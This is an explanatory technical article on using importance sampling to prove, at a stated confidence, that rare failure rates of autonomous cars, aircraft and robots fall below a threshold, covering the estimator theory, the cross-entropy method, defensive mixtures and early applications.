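# Importance sampling in statistical safety proofs for robots and autonomous vehicles

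## What a statistical safety proof must show, and why plain testing is too slow

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. The analyst samples the conditions that lead to a rare event more often than they occur in reality, then weights each result to correct for the oversampling. Engineers use the method for robots, aircraft and autonomous vehicles, whose dangerous failures are so rare that ordinary testing seldom produces one. It can be used in a statistical safety proof, which is an argument, at a stated level of confidence, that a machine's failure rate is below a fixed limit.

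A car is driving itself along a motorway when a van from the next lane moves into the gap ahead of it, which traffic engineers call a cut-in. The *scenario* is the whole encounter, from the start of the lane change until the two vehicles have either settled into their new order or collided. A few quantities describe it: both speeds, the gap, how quickly the van crosses, whether its driver then brakes, and how much grip the road offers. Let x stand for these quantities. A *failure* is an outcome that the engineers have ruled unacceptable beforehand, here a collision. The function f(x) equals 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it does not.

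Most cut-ins are harmless, and a few are vicious. The *nominal distribution* P gives the probability with which each kind occurs in operation. The *residual risk* is then the average of f over that distribution,

R = E_P[f(x)] = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx,

which is simply the probability that a scenario from real operation ends in failure. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, start from this definition. The car industry has used the term more loosely. In the standard ISO 26262, residual risk is whatever risk remains after the safety measures are in place, and Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the "microscopic" risk of a single scenario from the "macroscopic" average that a new system imposes on society. A statistical proof concerns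 the average. A car could collide every time a van cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard, and still have a very low residual risk, provided that vans hardly ever do this.

The claim also includes two numbers. The *threshold* θ is the highest residual risk the claim allows, and the *error allowance* δ is the permitted chance that the proof is wrong. A car whose true risk is above θ may still pass if, by luck, the test runs contain few or no failures. A valid procedure keeps the probability of such a false pass at or below δ for every true risk above θ. Its *confidence* is 1 − δ. Confidence describes the procedure, so 95% confidence means that at most one in twenty unsafe systems would pass, not that this particular car has a 95% probability of being safe.

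### Estimate, absolute proof, bounded risk

He and colleagues contrast three aims that a safety argument can have. The most common is empirical evaluation, in which engineers run many scenarios in a simulator, count the failures and report the failure rate with a confidence interval. For the cut-in, they might simulate a hundred thousand vans drawn from recorded traffic. The interval accounts for sampling error, but it applies only to the simulated car among simulated vans. If the real brakes respond later than the modelled ones, the true risk can lie far outside the interval.

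The other extreme is what He and colleagues call provable deterministic safety, a mathematical proof that f(x) = 0 for every possible scenario. One counterexample refutes such a claim, and counterexamples are easy to find in the cut-in, since no car can avoid a van that swerves into it from half a metre away. The engineer has to exclude those cases by assuming, for example, that other drivers keep a minimum gap, and the proof then holds only where the assumption does. The computation required also grows steeply with the size of the neural networks and the variety of the surroundings. This approach has worked for simple systems, but He and colleagues know of no proof that a car in real traffic will never crash.

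Their own proposal, provable probabilistic safety, lies between the two. It tolerates failures in some scenarios but requires a proof that R < θ. Because the claim is about a probability, sampling can support it. Unlike an empirical evaluation, however, a proof must bound every source of difference between the failure rate in the simulator and the risk on the road, including errors in the simulated car and its surroundings. He and colleagues rate this aim as reliable as the deterministic one and nearly as feasible as simulation. Their reliability rating is generous, because a deterministic proof, where one exists, has no error allowance and does not depend on how often each kind of scenario occurs, whereas a bounded-risk proof fails if vans cut in more sharply than the nominal distribution allows. The main argument for the weaker claim is that it might be possible to prove.

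### How low the threshold lies

He and colleagues give example values for θ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for cars, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for manipulation robots, which grasp and move objects. They take the aircraft figure from European certification specifications for small aeroplanes and the robot figure from a 2025 article by Howe and Liu on the reliability of robotic manipulation.

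The figure for cars, 5 × 10⁻⁷, is the number of deaths per inhabitant per year, although He and colleagues describe it as a crash rate. They cite Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, a survey of what risks the public would accept. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, a follow-up by Liu, Wang and Vincent that reuses the Chinese survey data, shows the unit. Respondents judged statements of the form "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes". The researchers fitted a curve of acceptance against frequency to the answers of 260 people, and at 5 × 10⁻⁷ half the respondents would accept the risk from self-driving vehicles. The figure is a survey result, not a regulator's rule. The corresponding value in South Korea was 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times as high, and the actual death rate on Chinese roads was 376 times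 the rate accepted in the Chinese survey.

Residual risk is defined as a probability per scenario, so all three figures have to be converted using exposure data. Suppose, for illustration, that cars travel 5,000 kilometres a year for each inhabitant and meet a cut-in every 10 kilometres. A limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year then allows at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per cut-in, and less if other situations also cause deaths. If one collision in a hundred is fatal, the limit for collisions is 10⁻⁷ per cut-in. Confusing deaths with crashes would therefore change the requirement, and the length of the test, by a factor of a hundred.

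### The cost of counting failures

Plain sampling, or ordinary Monte Carlo, draws scenarios with the same probabilities they have in operation and counts the failures. Two short calculations show how much testing it requires.

Take first the cheapest proof possible, in which n independent runs produce no failure at all. If the true risk were exactly θ, a clean record would have probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, and for any higher risk the probability would be lower still. The false-pass rate stays within the allowance when (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ. For small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is almost exactly −θ, so the condition becomes

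n ≥ ln(1/δ)/θ.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so a threshold of θ = 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to about 4.6 million, because the number of runs depends on the logarithm of δ. But each tenfold reduction in θ multiplies the number of runs by ten.

The same reasoning applies to test driving on real roads. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method, from an annex to ISO 21448, for calculating how far to test-drive automatic emergency brakes. The standard covers hazards that arise without a component failure. The engineer starts from the average distance between rear-end collisions in traffic statistics, tightens it by a safety factor, and assumes that unintended braking follows a Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently and at a constant rate. The probability of driving a distance n without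 an event is then e^(−θn), so the required distance is again ln(1/δ)/θ, now in kilometres.

Three million runs is the minimum, and a car that meets the safety threshold may still fail a test of that length. A car whose true risk is half the threshold has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. Even a car ten times safer than required fails the test about one time in four. The manufacturer can design the test to allow a few failures, but this requires more runs. Allowing one failure raises the number from 3/θ to about 4.7/θ.

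Often engineers want to know the risk itself and not merely that it lies below a limit, for instance to tell whether a software change has helped. Let p be the true failure probability in the simulator. Each run yields 0 or 1, with variance p(1 − p), so the average of n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the *relative error*,

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the test has collected. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that takes 100 million runs, or more than three years on a single processor at one second per simulated encounter.

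Absolute variance is a misleading measure of the estimate's accuracy. It is roughly p/n, where p is the failure probability and n the number of runs, so it shrinks as failures become rarer, and the estimate appears to improve even as the test becomes uninformative. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 runs, the standard error is 10⁻⁵, ten times p. In about 99 of 100 such tests, the engineers would see no failures and report a risk of zero with an apparent error of zero. Always answering "zero" without running any tests would give no variance and an error of only 10⁻⁶. Since the decision depends on whether the risk is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, the error must be small relative to p, so rare-event simulation methods are compared by their relative error.

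For the thresholds above, the two formulas lead to very different conclusions about plain sampling. The last column assumes that the true risk equals the threshold.

| System | Threshold | Failure-free test at 95% confidence | Estimate within 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year | 6 million person-years | 200 million person-years |
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours | 100 billion flight hours |
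| Manipulation robots | 10⁻⁴ per item | 30,000 items | 1 million items |

A robot that takes ten seconds per grasp can handle 30,000 items in three and a half days, so plain testing is enough for the basic proof at that threshold. But three billion flight hours would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

### Test miles and the curse of rarity

The best-known version of this calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in the United States. They found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not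 supply the evidence before the cars went on sale.

The formulas above give the same order of magnitude. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes some 300 million miles without a death, and estimating its death rate to within 10% takes about 10 billion miles. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles per hour day and night would need eleven years to drive the first distance and nearly four centuries to drive the second. GlobalSpec reported Paddock's remark at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*, she said that even 10 million would not be enough. A fleet that drove 10 million miles without a death would have shown only that its death rate was less than about thirty times the human rate.

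Fleets have grown since, so the comparison with 1.3 million miles is out of date, but the required distance has not changed. Two problems make it harder to cover. According to He and colleagues, a software update can change a vehicle's behaviour so much that the proof has to begin again, so a developer who updates often has little time to accumulate miles on any one version. A safer car also takes longer to test, because halving the risk doubles the average distance between failures. In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed ways to reduce the test driving, found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every one, and concluded that none could replace field testing entirely.

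Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of critical events causes problems well beyond the final test. Their "curse of rarity" is that these events are so improbable, among so many possible driving situations, that most data contain almost no information about them. This affects perception software when ordinary objects outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data work only for ratios below about a thousand to one. It also affects prediction and decision-making software, which has to learn from the near misses and crashes that the data lack.

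Liu and Feng's central argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network. The algorithm estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of data. Liu and Feng divide the data into critical events B and normal events, and assume that normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Setting their contributions to zero then removes their noise without changing the expected result. If the typical squared size of a contribution is the same for both kinds of event, the variance of the full average is at least 10ʳ times that of the average without the normal contributions, where r = −log₁₀ P(B). If critical events make up a millionth of the data, r is 6 and the variance of the full average is at least a million times as large.

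Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity r, which sounds more alarming than it is, because r is a logarithm and 10ʳ is just 1/P(B). Relative error is again the better guide. Under their assumptions, the variance of the full average need not rise as B becomes rarer, but the gradient that the algorithm is trying to detect shrinks sharply. An earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), made this point in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio. It follows that the data needed for a given relative error grow at least as 1/P(B)² if the normal events are kept, and at least as 1/P(B) if their noise is removed. The second rate is the same as for counting crashes by plain sampling. Liu and Feng acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised; they fit best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

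The rarity of failures and the number of variables in a traffic scene are separate problems, although they compound each other. If an engineer tried to cover all cut-ins with a grid of test cases, each added variable would multiply the number of cases. Plain sampling avoids this problem because the formula 1/√(np) doesn't include the number of variables. A scene with fifty road users takes no more runs than a scene with two if the failure probability is the same. Importance sampling addresses rarity, but the number of variables can affect it. According to Liu and Feng, its variance can grow so much in complex scenes that many existing methods handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

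## How re-weighted sampling works: the theory from the 1950s to 2000

Nuclear physicists had to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a particle passing through a radiation shield. A computer could follow a simulated particle from collision to collision, but a good shield stops nearly every particle, so nearly every simulated path was wasted. Herman Kahn of RAND worked on more efficient sampling for such calculations between 1948 and 1952, according to Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017). In *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, Kahn and Marshall (1953) then treated the general problem as one of mathematical statistics, seeking the same accuracy with fewer samples or better accuracy with the same amount of computing. Few theorems about optimal sampling existed, but they described several widely applicable ideas, including importance sampling.

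Kahn (1957) explains the idea with dice in *Monte Carlo*, a RAND draft written with Irwin Mann. Suppose we want to estimate by experiment how often two dice total three. With fair dice the probability is 1/18. If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, the probability rises to 2/9. This is four times the fair value, so each success must count as a quarter. For the same number of throws, the relative error of the estimate falls by slightly more than half. The factor of a quarter can be calculated from the loading alone, without knowing that the answer is 1/18.

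For the shield, Kahn recommended oversampling the events that help a particle get through: collisions that leave it moving forward, small energy losses, long forward jumps, and survival instead of absorption. In the cut-in example, the simulator would produce short gaps, hard braking, and slippery roads much more often than they occur in real traffic.

### The estimator and its variance

Let p(x) be the nominal density of scenario x and q(x) its density under the *proposal distribution*, from which the analyst actually draws. As before, p on its own is the failure probability in the simulator and f(x) equals 1 for a failure. The *importance weight* of a scenario is

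w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

so a scenario that comes up ten times as often in the test as in operation has a weight of one tenth. After n runs the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

The proof that this estimate is right on average takes two lines:

E_q[f(x) w(x)] = ∫ f(x) (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx
= ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = p.

Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. The cancellation works only if q(x) is greater than zero wherever a failure can occur, that is, wherever f(x)p(x) > 0. The proposal can leave out harmless scenarios without biasing the estimate. If it leaves out some failures, the estimate is too low on average by their nominal probability.

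The variance determines how many runs the analyst needs. Since f is either 0 or 1, f² equals f, and the variance of p̂ is

Var(p̂) = (E_q[f w²] − p²)/n = (E_P[f w] − p²)/n.

The second form uses one factor of w to change from the proposal back to the nominal distribution. It is the more convenient one, because E_P[f w] is simply p multiplied by w̄, the average weight of a failure when each failure counts as often as it occurs in operation. The relative error is therefore

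√((w̄/p − 1)/n).

Setting every weight to 1 gives the formula for plain sampling. For the same relative error, plain sampling needs (1 − p)/(w̄ − p) times as many runs as re-weighted sampling. This acceleration factor is close to 1/w̄ when w̄ is much larger than p. If failures have an average weight of one thousandth, re-weighted sampling needs about a thousandth as many runs. The weights of harmless scenarios do not affect the result, because the estimator multiplies them by zero.

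The same formula shows that importance sampling can be slower than plain sampling. A failure has a weight above 1 if the proposal draws it less often than it occurs in operation, and a few such failures can raise w̄ enough to cause this slowdown. If the weights have no upper limit, the variance may even be infinite, as Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*.

A proposal that suits one quantity can be very bad for another. Kahn noticed this with shields, where a proposal that estimates penetration well estimates reflection poorly. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives an example with a standard normal variable. Moving the sampling distribution to the point that only 1% of values exceed cut the variance of the estimated 1% probability by a factor of 37, but raised the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of 1,433.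 A proposal built to find collisions may likewise give poor estimates of unnecessary emergency braking.

### The ideal proposal

The variance would be zero if every run returned the same number. Because the runs average p, that number has to be p itself. Setting f(x)p(x)/q(x) = p for every scenario drawn, and solving for q, gives the ideal proposal:

q*(x) = f(x) p(x)/p.

The optimal sampling distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to failures. It produces failures in the same proportions as they occur in operation. Each has the weight p, the probability of failure, so a single run gives that probability exactly. Hesterberg credits the general form of this result to Kahn and Marshall.

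The difficulty is that p is in the denominator, so an analyst who could calculate the weight would already know the failure probability and would not need a test. Kahn's dice example has the same circularity. If the first die is loaded to show only a one or a two, with equal probability, and the second is loaded to always complete the three, every throw succeeds with a weight of 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18. But working out that loading requires solving the original problem. Kahn remarks that finding the perfect bias can take even more computation than solving the problem itself.

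Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, point out that Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates scenarios through a long series of random changes, can sample from q* without knowing p. But unweighted failures alone don't show how often failures happen, so practical methods look for a proposal that resembles q* and whose density the analyst can calculate.

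*Self-normalised* importance sampling, a common variant of the estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which is useful when the analyst knows the densities only up to a constant factor. This variant cannot approach zero variance. Its best proposal draws half the runs from failures and half from harmless scenarios, and a bound in Owen's slides implies a relative error of at least about 2/√n for a rare failure. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) shows that estimating the numerator and denominator separately removes this limit.

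In Hesterberg's normal example, with 40 runs per test and 2,000 repetitions, the self-normalised estimate of the 1% probability had a mean squared error about 60 times that of the ordinary weighted estimate. It was also less accurate than plain sampling. Hesterberg recommends the ordinary estimate for small probabilities, and an analyst who can compute both densities has no reason to use the self-normalised one instead.

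### Exponential tilting

*Exponential tilting* multiplies the nominal density by an exponential factor that grows in the dangerous direction:

q_t(x) = p(x) e^(t·x)/M(t), where M(t) = E_P[e^(t·x)].

Here t·x is a weighted sum of the quantities that describe the scenario, and the vector t determines how strongly the tilt acts on each. The importance weight is M(t)e^(−t·x), which is easy to compute. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. Tilting an exponential distribution gives another exponential distribution with a different mean. Kahn's long forward jumps are an early example of tilting, which shielding specialists called the exponential transformation.

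With a single variable, re-weighting can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, and the reduction grows as failures become rarer. In Hesterberg's example, the 37-fold reduction comes from tilting the normal distribution until its mean lies on the failure boundary, so that half of all runs fail. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the boundary lies 4.75 standard deviations from the original mean. By the variance formula, the same method then reaches a relative error of 10% after about 540 runs, while plain sampling needs 100 million.

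Re-weighted sampling is harder to get right when a scenario has many variables. Owen considers a software project of ten tasks, each with a random, exponentially distributed duration. The project takes about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. This happened in two of 10,000 plain simulations, which would suggest a probability six times the value he eventually obtained. He first tried making every task four times as long on average, which worked badly because a single one of the 10,000 runs had 43% of the total weight.

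Each tilted variable multiplies the weight by another random factor, so tilting tasks that hardly affect the finishing date only adds noise. Owen then lengthened just the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the project's end. With 200,000 runs, he estimated a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1% and roughly 1,200 times less variance than plain sampling. Traffic scenes have the same problem on a larger scale, since most road users have no part in any given collision.

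### The cross-entropy method

Owen found the right tasks by thinking about the project. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher at the Technion in Israel, developed a way for a computer to find the tilt from simulation data. His 1997 version looked for the parameters that minimise the variance, which is often hard. In 1999 he replaced the variance with a measure of distance that is easier to minimise.

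The analyst first chooses a family of proposals q_v with adjustable parameters v, such as normal distributions with adjustable means. The aim is to find the member closest to the ideal proposal q*, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called cross-entropy in this literature:

D(q*, q_v) = ∫ q*(x) ln(q*(x)/q_v(x)) dx.

Only the part that contains q_v depends on v. Substituting q* = f(x)p(x)/p, the analyst has to maximise

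(1/p) E_P[f(x) ln q_v(x)].

The unknown p is now only a constant factor, so it does not affect which v is best. The method can therefore aim at the ideal proposal without a value for p. For many standard families, the best parameters are simply a weighted average over the failures found so far.

But a first sample of a thousand scenarios will contain no failures if p is 10⁻⁶. The method therefore approaches failure through a series of easier targets, and for this it needs a score S(x) that measures how severe a scenario was, with a failure whenever S(x) reaches a fixed level γ. For the cut-in, S could be how close the two vehicles came. The algorithm, as de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, set it out, has five steps:

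1. Start with the nominal distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw a sample, typically of about 1,000 scenarios, and compute the score of each. Take as the temporary level the score that the worst 10% reach, or γ if that is lower.
3. Average the scenarios at or above the temporary level, weighting each by its nominal density divided by its density under the current proposal. The averages become the parameters of the next proposal.
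4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the temporary level equals γ.
5. Draw a large new sample from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate from it.

The new sample in the last step keeps the estimate unbiased, because its scenarios had no influence on the proposal that produced them.

De Boer and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small road network with five links of random, exponentially distributed length. They estimated the probability that the shortest route from one side to the other is at least 2 units long. The temporary level rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502 and 1.917, and reached 2 in the fifth round. By then the mean length of the first link had grown from 0.25 to 1.69. The mean length of the third had barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.13, because that link has little effect on whether the shortest route reaches 2 units.

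A final sample of 100,000 runs gave a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million runs for the same precision. De Boer and colleagues reported that processor time fell by a factor of about 2,000. The acceleration factor, which compares numbers of runs, was closer to 1,000.

The method becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. Kroese and colleagues tested it on an event defined by a sum of 80 random zeros and ones, with a true probability of about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. With 50,000 draws to fit the proposal and another 50,000 for the final sample, a typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a reported relative error of 30%. The true value was more than five reported standard errors away. When they instead fitted the parameters to draws from q* generated by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸.

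A proposal with a single peak can also concentrate on one kind of failure and undersample another. In a two-variable example from Owen, a failure occurs when either variable exceeds 6. The cross-entropy method moved its proposal towards one of the two failure regions and returned about half the true probability.

### Defensive mixtures

In the early 1980s a simulation textbook by Bratley, Fox and Schrage had concluded that "multidimensional importance sampling is risky", because nobody could guard against a badly chosen proposal. Hesterberg's answer was to include the nominal distribution in the proposal. Let g be a risk-seeking distribution, obtained by tilting, cross-entropy or expert judgement. The *defensive mixture* draws a share λ of the scenarios from g and the rest from operation as it is:

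q(x) = λ g(x) + (1 − λ) p(x).

Since q(x) is never less than (1 − λ)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − λ). (Hesterberg uses λ for the nominal share, so his bound is 1/λ.) The proposal can also generate every scenario that can occur, although it may generate some no more often than plain sampling would.

The bound on the weights limits the damage from a bad choice of g. The average weight of a failure, w̄, also cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 1/2 the test never needs more than about twice as many runs as plain sampling. But only a share λ of the runs benefits from a good g, and when g is already close to the ideal, the mixture can do much worse than g alone. Hesterberg generally draws between a tenth and a half of the runs from the nominal distribution, and more when g is doubtful or the test has to estimate several quantities.

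To make the estimate more precise, the analyst should fix the number of draws from each part of the mixture in advance instead of leaving it to chance, and should use the density of the whole mixture in the weight. Owen notes that dividing by only the density of the part a scenario came from gives a higher variance.

Hesterberg developed the technique for an electricity company in the western United States that burned oil only when its other sources fell short and wanted to know how much to store for the winter. In his simplified three-month model, the probability of running out was about 0.003. Cold weather and low supply could cause a shortage in any single month or combination of months, which gives seven ways to run out.

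A mixture of the nominal distribution and one tilted distribution estimated the shortage probability about 12 times as efficiently as plain sampling. When Hesterberg replaced the single tilted distribution with seven, one for each combination of months, the factor rose to 55. For the expected cost of shortages, the same change raised the factor from 26 to 212. For a car, the corresponding mixture would have one tilted distribution for each known kind of danger, such as vans that cut in too close or sudden braking ahead.

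Having many components raises a new worry, since some of them may be useless and waste runs. Art Owen and Yi Zhou showed in 2000 how to limit this waste with *control variates*, quantities whose true average the analyst already knows. For each component qⱼ, the ratio qⱼ(x)/q(x) has an average of exactly 1 under the mixture. If the sample average comes out at 1.03, the sample happens to contain too many scenarios of that kind, and a regression can remove the resulting error from the estimate. With the best regression coefficients, the variance is no larger than

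σⱼ²/(n λⱼ) for every component j,

where σⱼ² is the variance per run of sampling from component j alone and λⱼ is its share of the draws. The result is at least as precise as if the analyst had kept only the runs from the best component, without having to know which one that was.

### A worked example

Suppose the engineers can divide cut-ins into two classes before running them. Hard ones, in which the van leaves a very short gap and then brakes, make up 0.0001 of operation, and the car fails in 1% of them. It never fails in the ordinary ones. The failure probability is then

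p = 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

The engineers use a defensive mixture with λ = 1/2. Half the draws come only from hard scenarios, in the same relative proportions as in operation, and the other half come from the nominal distribution, which adds a few more hard ones.

| | Hard scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Proposal probability | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.50005 | 0.5 × 0.9999 = 0.49995 |
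| Importance weight | 0.0001/0.50005 ≈ 0.0002 | 0.9999/0.49995 = 2 |
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0 |

Under the proposal, a run ends in failure with probability 0.50005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005, or about once in 200 runs, and each failure adds 0.0002 to the sum. The average per run is 0.005 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁶, which is the true failure probability.

Every failure has the same weight, so w̄ ≈ 0.0002. The squared relative error after n runs is

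(w̄/p − 1)/n ≈ (200 − 1)/n = 199/n.

For a relative error of 10% this must equal 0.01, which gives n ≈ 19,900 runs. Plain sampling needs 100 million, so the acceleration factor is about 5,000. At one second per run, the test takes five and a half hours instead of more than three years.

Both tests collect about 100 failures, because every failure in the weighted test has the same weight. Importance sampling only makes the failures occur 5,000 times as often.

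Drawing only hard scenarios would halve the number of runs again, to about 9,900, because the defensive half of the test never produces a failure from the ordinary class. The defensive runs check the assumption that ordinary scenarios are safe. Reducing the number further requires knowing which hard scenarios are dangerous, since 99 out of 100 hard scenarios still end harmlessly.

### Effective sample size

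Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its length suggests. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

which Owen traces to work by Kong in 1992 and by Evans and Swartz in 1995. It comes from comparing two averages. If n independent outcomes all have variance σ² and the weights are fixed numbers, the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of nₑ outcomes has variance σ²/nₑ, and equating the two gives the formula. The value is n when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single run dominates. In Owen's software project, the failed attempt with all ten tasks tilted had an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs. The successful one had about 7,470 from 200,000.

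For rare failures the measure can mislead badly. In the cut-in example, 20,000 runs consist of about 10,000 with weight 2 and 10,000 with weight 0.0002. The sum of the weights is about 20,000 and the sum of their squares about 40,000, so

nₑ ≈ 20,000²/40,000 = 10,000.

A plain test of the same length would have an effective sample size of 20,000. By this measure the mixture is only half as good as plain sampling, yet it estimates the failure probability 5,000 times as efficiently. The formula for effective sample size treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, an assumption that Owen questions. Here the weights are related to the outcomes, because the small weights belong to exactly those scenarios in which failures occur.

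The formula is more useful when applied to the failed runs alone. The 100 failures in the example have equal weights, so their effective number is 100, which agrees with the relative error of 10%. If one failure had most of the weight, the effective number would be close to 1, however many failures the test had found. Hesterberg recommends similar checks that no small group of runs dominates the sum of squares used to calculate the standard error, and that the average weight over all runs is close to 1. He also warns that standard errors for rare events may be untrustworthy even in long tests, because the weighted results are so skewed. A small reported error is therefore not enough to establish a confidence bound.

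## First uses on aircraft, robots and cars, up to 2019

Engineers have no formula for which scenarios make a physical system fail, so they have to run scenarios one at a time in a simulator. To use importance sampling, they must decide which of the simulator's random inputs to alter, and how. In early work on robots and aircraft, researchers altered the steps of a plan or the disturbances along a path, while those working on cars altered the behaviour of other drivers.

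### Plans and flight paths

P-CIRCA is a planning program for autonomous systems that accepts a plan only if its probability of failure is below a set limit. It represents the world as states linked by random transitions, and simulates each plan until a sequential test has enough evidence to accept or reject it. This can take too long when failures are very rare. In *Improving Trust Estimates in Planning Domains with Rare Failure Events*, Potts, Krebsbach and colleagues (2013) wrote that it might take 10¹² simulated histories to see a single failure. They proposed raising the probability of transitions that lead to failure and weighting the results.

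Loops in the plan make this difficult. In their example, a system stays in one state and has a 0.0001 chance of failing at each of 200 steps, so it fails in about 2% of runs, almost as often late as early. If the analyst raises the chance to 0.5 per step, nearly every run fails, but half fail at the first step and only about one in 500 lasts beyond the ninth. A test of 500 runs will therefore contain hardly any later failures, and its estimate will typically be about a twentieth of the true risk.

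Potts and colleagues suggested unrolling the loop into a separate state for each time step, so that each failure time could have its own bias. Their formulas predicted much smaller errors when the first 100 steps were unrolled, but only for this toy example. They had not yet measured any savings on real plans.

They also argued, correctly, that biasing individual transitions is enough to reach zero variance when a plan has no loops. But their proof wrongly assumes that a graph without loops has no more paths than transitions. Twenty successive choices between two transitions give 40 transitions and over a million paths. The conclusion holds because the analyst can multiply the probability of each transition by the chance of failure from the state it leads to, and divide by the chance of failure from the state it leaves. Every failing path then has the same weight. As with any ideal proposal,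 the analyst would already have to know the failure probability they are trying to estimate.

In aviation, Youngjun Kim and Mykel Kochenderfer applied the cross-entropy method to the risk of collision between aircraft. In *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, Schmerling and Pavone (2016) studied a single simulated aircraft on a 13-second path past fixed obstacles. The planned path is clear, but gusts, imprecise controls and sensor errors push the aircraft off it. These disturbances are the random inputs, and they change at each of 100 time steps, so a flight can involve about 1,900 random numbers. The probability of failure, defined as any contact with an obstacle, was about 0.4%.

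To build the proposal, an algorithm searches for the most probable deviation that would bring each part of the aircraft into contact with each obstacle at each time step. It then shifts the distribution of the disturbances so that, in a simplified linear model, the average flight ends in that contact. The proposal is a defensive mixture of the nominal distribution and the shifted distributions for the nine most likely collisions. After every 20 flights, the algorithm adjusts the weights of these ten components to reduce the variance. Errors in the linear model make the proposal less efficient but do not bias the result, because the test flights follow the full equations of motion.

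In 30 tests of 1,000 flights each, the standard error averaged 0.043 percentage points with importance sampling, compared with 0.209 for plain sampling. The number of flights needed grows with the square of the precision, so plain sampling would need about 24 times as many flights to match this result, an acceleration factor of 24. Each weighted flight took nearly twice as long to process, so the saving in computing time was about twelvefold. Usable estimates took one to two seconds, which matters for a robot that has to check a path before following it.

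Schmerling and Pavone describe their confidence interval as a certificate of accuracy. It extends one standard error either side of the estimate, so it would contain the true value only about 68% of the time even if the estimates were normally distributed. The standard error is also estimated from the same flights. In one run with fixed shares, two collisions had very large weights, and an interval calculated before they appeared could not have allowed for them. Schmerling and Pavone used the self-normalised estimator, whose relative error for a rare failure cannot fall much below 2/√n, or 6% for 1,000 flights. Their relative error was already 10%, so a better proposal distribution could have reduced it only slightly.

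### A lane-change test, from data to crash rate

A group at the University of Michigan made the cut-in the standard example for cars, using an approach they called accelerated evaluation. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) started from recordings made by 98 ordinary cars around Ann Arbor. The cars had recorded 403,581 lane changes in front of them, and the researchers kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing.

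They described each cut-in by the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They used the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so that dangerous cut-ins have large values. For the nominal distribution, they drew the speed directly from the recorded values. They fitted a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, to the reciprocal of the gap, and an exponential distribution with a speed-dependent mean to the reciprocal of the time to collision. At a given speed the two reciprocals were nearly independent, so they could multiply the densities.

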